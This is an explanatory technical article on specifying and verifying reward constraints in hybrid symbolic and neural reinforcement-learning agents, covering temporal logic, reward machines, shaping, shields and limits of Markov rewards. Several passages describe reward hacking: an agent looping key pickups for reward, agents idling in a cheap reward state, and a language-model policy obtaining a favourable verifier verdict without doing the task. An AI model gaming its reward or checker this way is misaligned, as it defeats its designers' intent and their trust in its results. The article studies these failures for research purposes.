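# Reward constraints in hybrid symbolic and neural agents: how they are specified and verified

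## Hybrid agents, reward signals and what it means to constrain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. In this field, a reward constraint is a stated requirement on the rewards or on the behaviour that the agent's designers want them to produce. A hybrid agent combines neural networks, which learn from raw experience, with symbolic parts such as rules, automata, planners or proof checkers. The symbolic parts hold statements that a person can read and a computer can check, so designers can write a constraint exactly and, in some cases, prove something about it.

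### States, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write in *Reward Machines* as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function r(s, a, s′) gives the agent a number for that step. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent reached that state. The agent chooses actions using a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. In hybrid agents, the policy is usually a neural network.

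The agent's aim is to maximise not the next reward but the return, a total over time. The most common version is the discounted return,

G = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E is the average over everything that chance may bring. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step contributes 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and the same reward on the tenth step only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so a discounting agent prefers to be quick. An alternative is the limit-average return, which *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) defines as

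lim inf (t → ∞) of E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t].

The lim inf covers the case in which the running average does not converge. Under this measure, it does not matter how soon a reward arrives. A single reward of 1 adds nothing to the long-run average, while a reward of 1 on every fourth step gives an average of 0.25.

### Where the symbolic and neural parts meet

d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, separates systems that build formal reasoning into the neural network itself from hybrid systems, in which a symbolic component and a neural component remain distinct and pass information to each other. What passes between them differs a good deal from one hybrid system to another.

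Toro Icarte and colleagues use a symbolic structure to set the reward and a neural network to learn the policy. The structure is a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that picks the reward according to what has happened so far. The learning methods include two standard neural ones: deep Q-networks, which estimate how much return each action will bring, and deep deterministic policy gradient, which handles actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a joint. The argument for this design is that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

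A neural network can also turn camera images or sensor readings into facts, such as "there is coffee here", and the symbolic part then applies its rules to them. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning reward machines assume that such facts are detected perfectly, although real sensors and AI models make mistakes.

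In hybrid agents built on language models, the model writes a program or a proof and a symbolic checker evaluates it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, give as examples AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems, and agents that pair language models with checkers based on Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. The checker may only filter output, but it can also supply the reward during training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a system of the second kind, Goedel-Code-Prover, which breaks a theorem about a program into subgoals. Its developers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with Lean's verdicts as the reward signal. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic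 RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to obtain a favorable verdict without doing the intended task.

One agent may combine several of these arrangements. A delivery robot could recognise objects with one network, receive its reward from a finite-state machine that takes those objects as input, and choose its movements with a second network.

### The office robot

The standard small example in this literature is the office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues. A robot moves up, down, left and right on the floor plan of an office building, which contains a coffee machine, a mail room, an office, and decorations that the robot breaks if it steps on them. Its task is to collect coffee and bring it to the office without ever entering a decorated cell. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) still uses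 this delivery task, as the easiest in a series of tests. In the version of Parac and colleagues, the grid is 12 by 9 cells and the robot observes only its own coordinates.

The task is about coffee and decorations, while the robot's state is a pair of coordinates. A labelling function connects the two. Formally it is a function L: S × A × S → 2^P, where P is a set of propositions (coffee, office, decoration and so on) and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. For each step it returns the propositions that are true. Parac and colleagues give the case of a robot that moves left from cell (4, 6) to cell (3, 6), where the coffee machine stands; the label of that step is {coffee}. If the robot then goes right, back to (4, 6), and down twice to the office at (4, 4), the whole run has the labels

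{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office},

with the starting position included. On a grid the labelling function is a lookup table. In a robot with a camera it is partly a neural network.

A specification is then a statement about such sequences of labels. For the office robot it is

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration.

The symbol ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The capital letters are operators of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines the four operators needed here, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

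| Operator | True at a given step if | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ is true at the following step | X office: the robot is in the office one step from now |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later step | F office: the robot gets to the office sooner or later |
| G φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬decoration: the robot never enters a decorated cell |
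| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | ¬office U coffee: the robot stays out of the office until it reaches the coffee machine |

The position of each operator matters. The inner "F office" applies from the step at which coffee is true, so a robot that passes through the office first and finishes at the coffee machine fails. "G ¬decoration" covers the entire sequence, including whatever the robot does after the delivery, whereas "¬decoration U office" would protect the decorations only until the robot's first visit to the office. Nested operators can also count, within limits. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, written ¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p). This formula means that the car eventually visits a petrol station and, from the next step on, never visits one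 again. LTL deals with infinite sequences. Its variant LTLf deals with finite ones, where "always" means until the episode ends.

### The automaton and the product

To check a formula directly, one would have to keep the whole history of labels. An automaton makes this unnecessary. It is a machine with a finite number of internal states that takes in one label at a time and moves between its states accordingly, and every LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. Four states are enough for the office robot:

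- q₀: no coffee yet
- q₁: coffee collected, not yet delivered
- q₂: coffee delivered
- q₃: a decoration is broken

The automaton starts in q₀. A label containing coffee moves it from q₀ to q₁, and a label containing office moves it from q₁ to q₂. A label containing decoration moves it from any state to q₃, which it can never leave. Other labels leave the state unchanged. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton reaches q₂ and stays there forever. On the five labels above, it passes through q₀, q₁, q₁, q₁ and q₂. For a task that never ends, such as visiting two offices over and over, the automaton instead accepts a run that returns to a designated state infinitely often.

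In the short run above, the robot stands in cell (4, 6) twice. The first time it should go left, to the coffee machine, and the second time down, to the office. A policy that receives only the coordinates cannot distinguish these visits. The reward also depends on the past, because entering the office should be rewarded only after the robot has fetched coffee, so the Markov condition fails.

The remedy is to pair the state of the environment with the state of the automaton. The result is the product, a larger Markov decision process with states (s, q). Its transition probabilities are

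p′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if q′ is the state to which the label L(s, a, s′) takes the automaton from q, and 0 otherwise.

With 108 cells and four automaton states, the product has at most 432 states. Cell (4, 6) before the coffee and cell (4, 6) after it are different states. The reward therefore depends only on the current pair and the step the robot takes from it, and ordinary learning algorithms apply again. Manganaris and colleagues describe the automaton state as the minimal "memory" that such a task needs. Each run of the original process corresponds to exactly one run of the product, so a policy has the same probability of satisfying the formula in both. The learner does not need to know p in advance, since it can update q from the labels as it moves.

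### Three meanings of "reward constraint"

"Reward constraint" can mean a condition on the reward function's values, a rule about behaviour that designers convert into reward, or a rule about behaviour that they enforce separately from the reward. The distinction matters because a proof that the reward function has some property may guarantee nothing about what the agent does.

In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) have an engineer write the reward function as a short program, leaving the reward values blank and setting logical conditions on them. An algorithm then fills in the values from expert demonstrations. In one task, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One condition is that no other reward may exceed the reward for the goal. This is not sufficient, because if the reward for picking up the key exceeds the penalty for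 dropping it, the agent can accumulate reward by repeatedly doing both. For example, with a reward of 2 for picking up, a penalty of 1 for dropping and a discount factor γ of 0.99, repeating the two actions forever yields a discounted total of about 51, five times a goal reward of 10. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) gives an example of a condition of the right form to prevent this, which requires two unknown rewards to sum to at most zero.

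For the office robot, a natural condition of this type is that damage never raises the reward. If r(q, σ) is the reward for label σ in automaton state q, the condition is

r(q, σ ∪ {decoration}) ≤ r(q, σ) for every q and every σ.

Anyone can check this condition by going through a finite table, without running the robot, but it is quite weak. Suppose the reward is 1 for delivery and 0 for everything else, and the episode continues after a breakage. The condition holds because damage adds no reward. But with γ = 0.9, a four-step route across a decoration earns 0.73 and a ten-step detour earns 0.39, so a robot following the best policy tramples the decoration. Zhou and Li note that meeting the conditions does not guarantee an effective reward function.

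Designers who turn a rule on behaviour into reward choose numbers that favour the conduct they want. The reward machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues gives a reward of 1 for a delivery with all decorations intact and ends the episode with no reward as soon as the robot breaks one. The route across the decoration is now worth 0, so the detour is better. But the rule has become an incentive, and a stronger incentive can outweigh it. Suppose the floor is slippery and a four-step route runs beside a decoration, with a 10% chance that the robot slides into it. That route is worth 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66, still more than the safe detour. Marra and colleagues point out more generally that rewards permit trade-offs and do not by themselves guarantee compliance.

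The remaining option is to leave the rule out of the reward and enforce it separately. The robot earns reward only for deliveries, and a shield, a component outside the learner, blocks or replaces any action that would take it into a decorated cell. A softer version sets a separate limit on accumulated damage. Marra and colleagues distinguish enforcing a rule in this way from encouraging compliance with it, but add that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. A shield that receives the wrong label for a cell, or whose model of the floor leaves out the slipping, will let the robot enter a decorated cell.

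### Verification and validation

Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, while validation means finding out whether the specification is the right one. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) phrases these as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction, placing specification and validation before design, and verification after it.

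Verifying the office robot means proving that its runs satisfy F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration. One method is model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a model of the system and either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or produces one that does not. Validating the formula means comparing it with what the people in the office want, which it matches poorly. The proposition "coffee" is true whenever the robot stands at the machine, whether or not it leaves with a full cup. There is no deadline, so the robot could deliver the coffee a week late and still satisfy the formula. No proposition mentions people, so it could also knock someone over on the way. Marra and colleagues state that for a proof to carry over to what the user wanted, the specification has to capture the requirement faithfully and the model's computations have to respect the intended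 meaning of the symbols. A proof cannot establish the first of these conditions, because what the office staff want is not written in the logic.

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. For example, an agent might endlessly pick up and drop a key instead of opening the door. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* attributes reward hacking to systems that optimise rigidly for the literal specification rather than what the user intended.

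## Stating a constraint as a formula or a reward machine

The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration is true or false of a whole run, but a learning agent needs a numerical reward after every step. A reward machine provides these rewards. Designers can write the machine by hand, translate it from a formula, compute it with a planner or generate it with a language model.

### The reward machine

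Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a set of propositions P as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every episode starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, outside U, in which the episode ends. (It has nothing to do with the temporal operator F.)
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function. It gives the next machine state from the current one and the current label.
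- δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function. It gives the reward for that same step.

In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over environment states and actions. The reward can then also depend on details that the labels leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. A machine for a never-ending task has no terminal states.

The office robot needs two ordinary states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (coffee collected), and two terminal states, "delivered" and "broken".

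| Current state | Label of the step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | contains decoration | broken | 0 |
| u₀ | contains coffee but not decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | contains decoration | broken | 0 |
| u₁ | contains office but not decoration | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The four steps of the delivery run in the previous section have the labels {coffee}, {}, {} and {office}. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁, stays there for two steps and ends in "delivered". The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the discounted return is 0.73 with γ = 0.9. If the robot instead steps on a decoration after fetching the coffee, the machine goes from u₀ to u₁ to "broken" and the return is 0. If the robot visits the office before fetching the coffee, the machine stays in u₀ and gives no reward for the visit, but the robot can still complete the task.

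The episode ends at delivery, so this machine protects the decorations only until then, while the formula protects them forever. It is hard in general to determine whether maximising a machine's reward also satisfies the formula behind it, and the next section discusses this question.

A machine with a single state can reproduce any ordinary reward function. Additional states let the reward depend on the past, as long as a finite automaton can distinguish the relevant histories. For example, a machine with one state per delivery count can give a larger reward for the third delivery than for the first. However, it cannot make the reward for the n-th delivery proportional to n when n has no upper limit.

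### What the learner gains from seeing the machine

An ordinary learning algorithm receives only the reward. If it also has the tables for δᵤ and δᵣ, it can get more out of each step. Suppose the robot takes action a and moves from s to s′. The floor is the same whether or not the robot is carrying coffee, so the algorithm can work out what the step would have earned in every other machine state. The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), stores one experience for each machine state ū:

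(s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))).

If the robot enters the office without coffee, an ordinary learner records only that the step earned nothing. With CRM, it also records that the same step would have earned 1 in u₁, so it begins to learn the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee machine. Tabular Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimated return for every action in every state, converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. CRM keeps this guarantee because the added experiences follow the true transition probabilities.

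A hierarchical method also uses the reward machine to divide the task. It trains one small policy for each transition, such as the one from u₀ to u₁, and a higher-level policy that chooses which of them to run. For a robot that must bring both coffee and mail, in either order, this makes nine policies, including those for staying in the same machine state. Each one earns a bonus for causing its transition, so it learns to do this as soon as possible, regardless of what comes afterwards. The policy for fetching coffee therefore goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when another one is on a shorter route to the office.

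The original experiments, from 2020, support this. A simulated running robot with six joints had to go back and forth between two points. By the end of training, it averaged nine laps per episode with CRM and about six with the hierarchical method, because the hierarchical method made it run at full speed up to each point and overshoot. On a one-way course with five checkpoints and a reward only at the last, the hierarchical method did better and finished in under 90 steps. CRM needed 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable, because an experience that earned no reward in one machine state mostly earned none in the others either.

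Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *Do It for HER*, using a simulated car in a parking lot. CRM helped when the automaton was large but made little difference when the goal was hard to find. They added hindsight experience replay, which stores a failed run a second time as if the place where it ended had been the goal. On one of the harder parking tasks, only the agent that used both methods learned a successful policy.

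### Potential-based shaping

The office machine pays nothing until the delivery, so a robot that starts out moving at random may go for a long time without any reward. Extra rewards along the way would help, but they can change which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping adds rewards in a form that cannot do so. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to each pair x = (s, u) of environment state and machine state. The new reward for a step from x to x′ is

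r′ = r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Over a run x₀, x₁, …, x_T, the discounted sum of the additions is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(x_T) − Φ(x_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

Every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. If the run ends, the last term is 0 provided that Φ is 0 in all terminal states. If the run never ends, the last term shrinks to 0 provided that γ < 1 and Φ is bounded. The new return is therefore the old one minus Φ(x₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the return of every policy shifts by the same amount, and a policy that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999.

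Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the reward machine. They calculate the best return v(u) an agent could get from each machine state u if it could choose any label at each step, then set Φ(u) = −v(u). With γ = 0.9, this gives Φ(u₀) = −0.9, Φ(u₁) = −1 and Φ = 0 in both terminal states.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| stay in u₀ | 0 | 0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁ | 0 | 0 |
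| stay in u₁ | 0 | 0.1 |
| u₁ to delivered | 1 | 2 |
| u₀ to broken | 0 | 0.9 |
| u₁ to broken | 0 | 1 |

The good episode above now earns rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, for a return of 1.63, and the bad one earns 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9. Both returns are exactly 0.9 higher than before.

In the last two rows, the robot receives a reward for breaking a decoration, but it gains nothing over idling in u₀ forever, which also earns 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + … = 0.9. Giving "broken" a lower potential than "delivered" would remove this reward, but it would also remove the guarantee, because the discounted total reward of a run that ends in "broken" at step T would then shift by an extra γ^T Φ(broken), which depends on what the agent did. The theorem also covers only which policies are best, not how fast an agent finds them. In the 2020 experiments, shaping sped up CRM and ordinary Q-learning on grids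 but did not help in the continuous environments.

### Tasks that never end

Discounted reward can favour a policy that eventually fails at a task meant to go on forever. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that patrols four corner rooms, A, B, C and D. An electrical wire dangles in the corridor between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A to B through D and C and returning the same way. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens the shorter route.

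Suppose each corridor takes ten steps, the repair takes no time, each completed round gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. A round by the safe route takes 60 steps, and repeating it forever gives a discounted return of about 1.22. A round of the short circuit takes 40 steps and gives a return of about 2.04 if the repair succeeds, so the expected return of the risky plan is 0.8 × 2.04 ≈ 1.63. The policy with the highest expected return therefore wrecks the robot one time in five.

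An omega-regular reward machine has accepting transitions as well as rewards. Omega-regular properties are the properties of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise, and they include everything LTL can express. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. It then maximises discounted reward among the policies that achieve this maximum. If completing a round is an accepting transition, this probability is 1 for the safe route and 0.8 for the repair, so the agent chooses the safe route at any discount factor.

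The designer of a plain reward machine could instead penalize damage, but the penalty would have to be large enough for these particular corridors and probabilities. A drawback of the strict priority is that even the slightest gain in probability outweighs any loss of speed. Rewards are still needed for mere preferences, as in Hahn and colleagues' example of a robot that must bring both mail and coffee, and should preferably fetch the mail first so that the coffee stays hot.

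### Conditions on numbers and data

The propositions in a reward machine are simply true or false, and somebody has to program the labelling function that decides which. Olivieri and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must reach a certain place and pick up a certain object below a certain weight. In first-order temporal logic, the condition can stand in the formula itself:

(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10.

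Their language, LTLf modulo theories, is LTLf with statements about numbers and other kinds of data in place of bare propositions. They replace each statement with a letter, which leaves an ordinary LTLf formula, and translate that formula into an automaton. At every step an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such statements hold, determines which letters are true. The solver serves as the labelling function, so a new task in the same environment requires only a new formula.

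The language can express no more about the order of events than before, since the result is still a finite automaton. The full logic also has operators that compare a variable with its own value at the next step. These make the logic undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every formula, and the researchers left them out. The formula therefore cannot directly state that the load has become lighter since the last step.

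Signal temporal logic (STL) also works with numerical conditions, but it measures how strongly they hold. Its temporal operators have time limits, and each formula has a score, called its robustness, which is positive when the formula is true and negative when it is false. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) define the robustness of f(y) > b as f(y) − b. They define the robustness of "and" as the minimum of the two scores and of "or" as the maximum. "Always" therefore takes the minimum over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

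A graded score used as a reward can stay the same even when the agent makes progress, if the score is the minimum over several conditions. For example, a robot on a grid that starts at (0, 0) and has to reach a cell with x > 5 and y > 5 does not raise its score by increasing x alone.

| Position | Score of x > 5 | Score of y > 5 | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
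| (1, 0) | −4 | −5 | −5 | −9 |
| (6, 0) | 1 | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| (6, 6) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (12, 4) | 7 | −1 | −1 | 6 |

From the starting cell, a step right or up doesn't change the minimum. The robot can walk six cells to the right and satisfy the first clause without receiving any signal of progress. If the scores are added instead, each of these steps raises the sum, but the sum is higher at (12, 4), where the second clause is false, than at (6, 6), where both are true.

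Gómez Ruiz and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by using STL to trigger the transitions of reward machines. When a robustness score passes a threshold, the machine changes state and gives a fixed reward. Several machines can run in parallel, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards.

In one task, a cart balancing a pole has to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earns 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents kept earning 2 per step and never went to B. The researchers added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. A plain reward machine would need hundreds of states to count those steps. All ten training runs with the second machine reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some of the runs without it stayed near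 800.

Their results on a key-and-door task are weaker evidence for STL, because the formulas only state that the robot eventually has the key and eventually opens the door, which a plain reward machine can express just as well. On a 12 × 12 grid, the average reward was 0.98, compared with 0.20 for an agent given only the environment's reward.

### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the restraining bolt in 2019 for cases where the people who want to impose a rule did not build the agent. The bolt is a monitor that tracks a rule written in LTLf or a related logic and adds its own rewards to those the agent already receives. The agent does not have the formula and does not need to share its vocabulary, because the bolt's propositions come from features of the world that, as Olivieri and colleagues note, the agent may be unable to observe.

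Suppose an office robot has learned only to deliver coffee and observes only its coordinates. The manager installs a bolt with a camera that detects broken decorations, and the bolt subtracts 1 from the robot's reward for each breakage. The robot has no concept of a decoration, but it can learn that certain cells reduce its reward by 1.

When a rule depends on the past, such as "after the mail room, go to the office before going anywhere else", the reward does too, so the robot must also receive the current state of the bolt's automaton as an input. The robot can treat this state as a number without any information about what it represents.

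The robot can only avoid penalties that it can predict from its observations. If somebody moves the decorations every night, it can no longer predict from its coordinates which cells carry a penalty. As with any rule turned into reward, a large enough reward for a delivery will outweigh the penalty.

### Machines written by planners and language models

Writing a reward machine by hand is slow, and it is easy to require more than the task does. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best policy for a machine need not be the best policy for the task. In its example, an agent in a crafting game has to build a bridge, either by taking wood and iron to a factory or by taking wood and grass to a toolshed. A machine that prescribes wood, then iron, then the factory will send the agent past nearby iron to look for wood first. A machine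 translated from the formula "eventually there is a bridge" specifies too little, because it has no intermediate stages for the learner to use.

They solve this by using a planning program to find every plan that achieves the goal, then building a single reward machine that accepts all of them. Each plan orders two steps only where one depends on the other. They prove that the best policy for this machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy for a machine built from any one of the plans. In the worst case, however, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions.

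A planner needs a formal description of what each action requires and changes, but a language model can start from ordinary English. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a description of the task and an image of the environment. The model writes the reward machine, the labelling functions as Python code, and a short instruction for each machine state. The learning agent receives these instructions in numerical form. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, though a person can do this instead.

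People had to help with several tasks. In one, the agent had to pick up a key and unlock a door, but the reward machine had no transition for dropping the key. In another, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. For a set of robot-arm tasks, the machine had the right events but the wrong reward values, so the robot learned to grasp the object but did not move it until a person rescaled the rewards. The model needed no help with a game resembling Minecraft, where the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before mining a diamond.

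On three long grid tasks, the trained agents came close to the maximum reward while all the comparison methods failed, although the averages come from only three training runs.

For a further 1,000 tasks, another language model, from the Qwen family, judged whether the machines were correct, with no manual check. Larger models scored better. These judgments do not prove that the machines are correct, and one of the best scorers, Qwen3-32B, belongs to the same family as the judge.

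Creus Castanver and colleagues also argue that their machines leave the best policy for the original task unchanged, provided no loop of transitions has a positive total reward. In the key task, picking up the key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1. These amounts cancel exactly only without discounting. With γ = 0.99 and the loss one step after the gain, a net reward of 0.001 remains each time. Under potential-based shaping, losing the key would subtract 0.1/γ ≈ 0.101, and the two would cancel.

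*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more rigorous check. It uses a behaviour tree, a structure common in robotics. At every step, a program goes through the tree from the root to find the first unfinished subtask. The tree gives the agent a reward when a subtask becomes complete and a penalty when it is undone, for example when the agent drops a key. It also limits the available actions, so an agent next to a door can only turn or operate the door. The researchers supply a template, and ChatGPT-5 fills in the subtasks, the permitted actions, and formulas for when each subtask is complete and when the agent is close to the relevant object.

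Z3, an SMT solver, then checks the formulas against a symbolic model of the environment, for all runs up to a fixed length. There are three main conditions:

- If the task is complete at the end of a run, each subtask was complete at some point.
- Just before a subtask becomes complete, the agent is close to the relevant object.
- There are successful runs in which subtasks, once complete, stay complete.

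When a condition fails, the language model receives a description of the failure, with a counterexample if there is one, and revises the formula. In a task with six rooms, the agent must open the unlocked door of one room, fetch a key there and use it to unlock another door. For the first subtask, the model had defined "door opened" as the door's state being "open". But an agent standing in the doorway hides the door, and the state then reads −1, so the subtask no longer appeared complete. In a task with a robot gripper, a block could reach its target before the formula counted the gripper as close to it. The model corrected both faults. Most of the final checks took less than a minute, and all took less than ten.

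In the six-room task, the hardest of the five, agents trained with the tree succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% without the action limits. Agents rewarded only for finishing the whole task almost never succeeded in any task. These results show that the tree's rewards and action limits help, but not whether the verification does, because Potteiger and colleagues did not train any agents on the faulty formulas for comparison.

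The proofs also depend on the accuracy of the symbolic model, which matches the environment's rules for the grid tasks but is a simplification for the gripper. None of the three conditions concerns the size of the rewards, so the check would have missed a fault like the one that left the robot arm holding its object.

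## When maximising the reward also satisfies the constraint

A translation from a formula to rewards is faithful if every policy that maximises the reward also satisfies the formula as well as possible. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define this precisely and call it an optimality-preserving translation. It is a computable function that takes the states, the actions, the initial state, the labelling function and the formula, and returns a reward specification. For every transition function p, it has to meet this condition:

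every policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

The translation does not take p as an input, because a learning agent usually starts without knowing it. The same rewards therefore have to work however slippery the floor is. The condition requires only the highest achievable probability of success. If the best possible policy delivers the coffee safely 80% of the time, maximising a faithful reward leads to a policy that also succeeds 80% of the time.

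### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

An ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′) has no memory and cannot express some tasks, even when the designer knows the environment completely. Suppose an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, A and B, and turns left or right in each. Its task is to turn the same way every time, so "always left" and "always right" are acceptable, but the two mixed policies (left in A and right in B, or the reverse) are not.

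Suppose some reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal. Let V*(s) be the highest return available from room s, and Q*(s, a) the highest return available after taking action a there. The Bellman equation states that V*(s) is the maximum of Q*(s, a) over the actions. "Always left" is optimal and visits both rooms, so left must be a best action in both:

Q*(A, left) = V*(A) and Q*(B, left) = V*(B).

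By the same reasoning, right is a best action in both rooms. Any policy that takes a best action in every room is optimal, so the mixed policies are optimal too.

Letting one acceptable policy earn more than the other does not help. If the agent starts in A, each policy has a return of (a + γb) / (1 − γ²), where a is its reward in A and b its reward in B. The two acceptable policies have the same total return as the two mixed ones, because each pair includes every reward once. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both rank above both mixed ones.

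Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an equivalent example with two states and two actions, where the agent has to take a different action in each state. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike.

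A reward machine solves the two-room task easily. It stores the direction of the first turn and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent turns that way again.

Not knowing the environment is a separate difficulty. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A designer who knows the environment can penalise the states from which the agent cannot return, but one who doesn't know it cannot list those states. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward function expresses such an instruction in every environment. LTL does not help here, because its formulas describe what happens in a run, not what could have happened.

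Skalse and Abate mostly apply a stricter standard than Alur and colleagues, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. They argue that an agent in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy, so the ranking of the others matters. The stricter standard is much harder to meet. Any single deterministic policy without memory is optimal under some reward function. But if a task combines several rewards, an ordinary reward function can reproduce the full ranking only when the task amounts to a weighted sum of them. The task "deliver as much coffee as possible while keeping expected damage below a limit" is not such a sum, except in degenerate cases.

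### Discounting and the risky route

Suppose an agent receives a single reward of 1 on the step after it reaches a goal. A safe route reaches the goal with certainty in 20 steps. A risky route takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9, but an agent that fails can never reach the goal. The safe route is better for the formula F goal. The discounted return is γ²⁰ for the safe route and 0.9γ for the risky one.

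| Discount factor γ | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.891 |
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.899 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best policy takes the risky route. The safe route is better only if γ¹⁹ > 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9945. If the safe route takes 200 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.9995. If the risky route also succeeds 99% of the time, the threshold is about 0.99995. A designer who knows the routes and their success rates can choose γ accordingly, but that leaves the agent little to discover.

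Alur and colleagues prove that no reward works at a fixed discount factor. In their environment, the agent chooses between gambling and waiting. Gambling leads to the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. Waiting leads to a state from which the agent moves to the goal with probability 1 − p₃ on each step.

If p₁ and p₃ are both 1, the gamble always reaches the goal and the wait never does, so a faithful reward has to give the gamble a higher return by some margin. If both probabilities are very slightly lower, waiting becomes the right choice, because the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually, while the gamble sometimes fails. But if the wait is long enough, discounting reduces the reward that follows it to almost nothing, and the gamble still has the higher return. For example, with γ = 0.99, a chance of 0.001 of leaving the waiting state on each step, and a reward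 of 1 for reaching the goal, waiting has a return of about 0.09. A gamble that succeeds 99% of the time has a return of 0.98.

The proof works for reward machines with any number of states, so it covers every discounted reward, no matter how much of the past the reward depends on. A small change to the argument gives the same result for safety formulas such as G ¬decoration.

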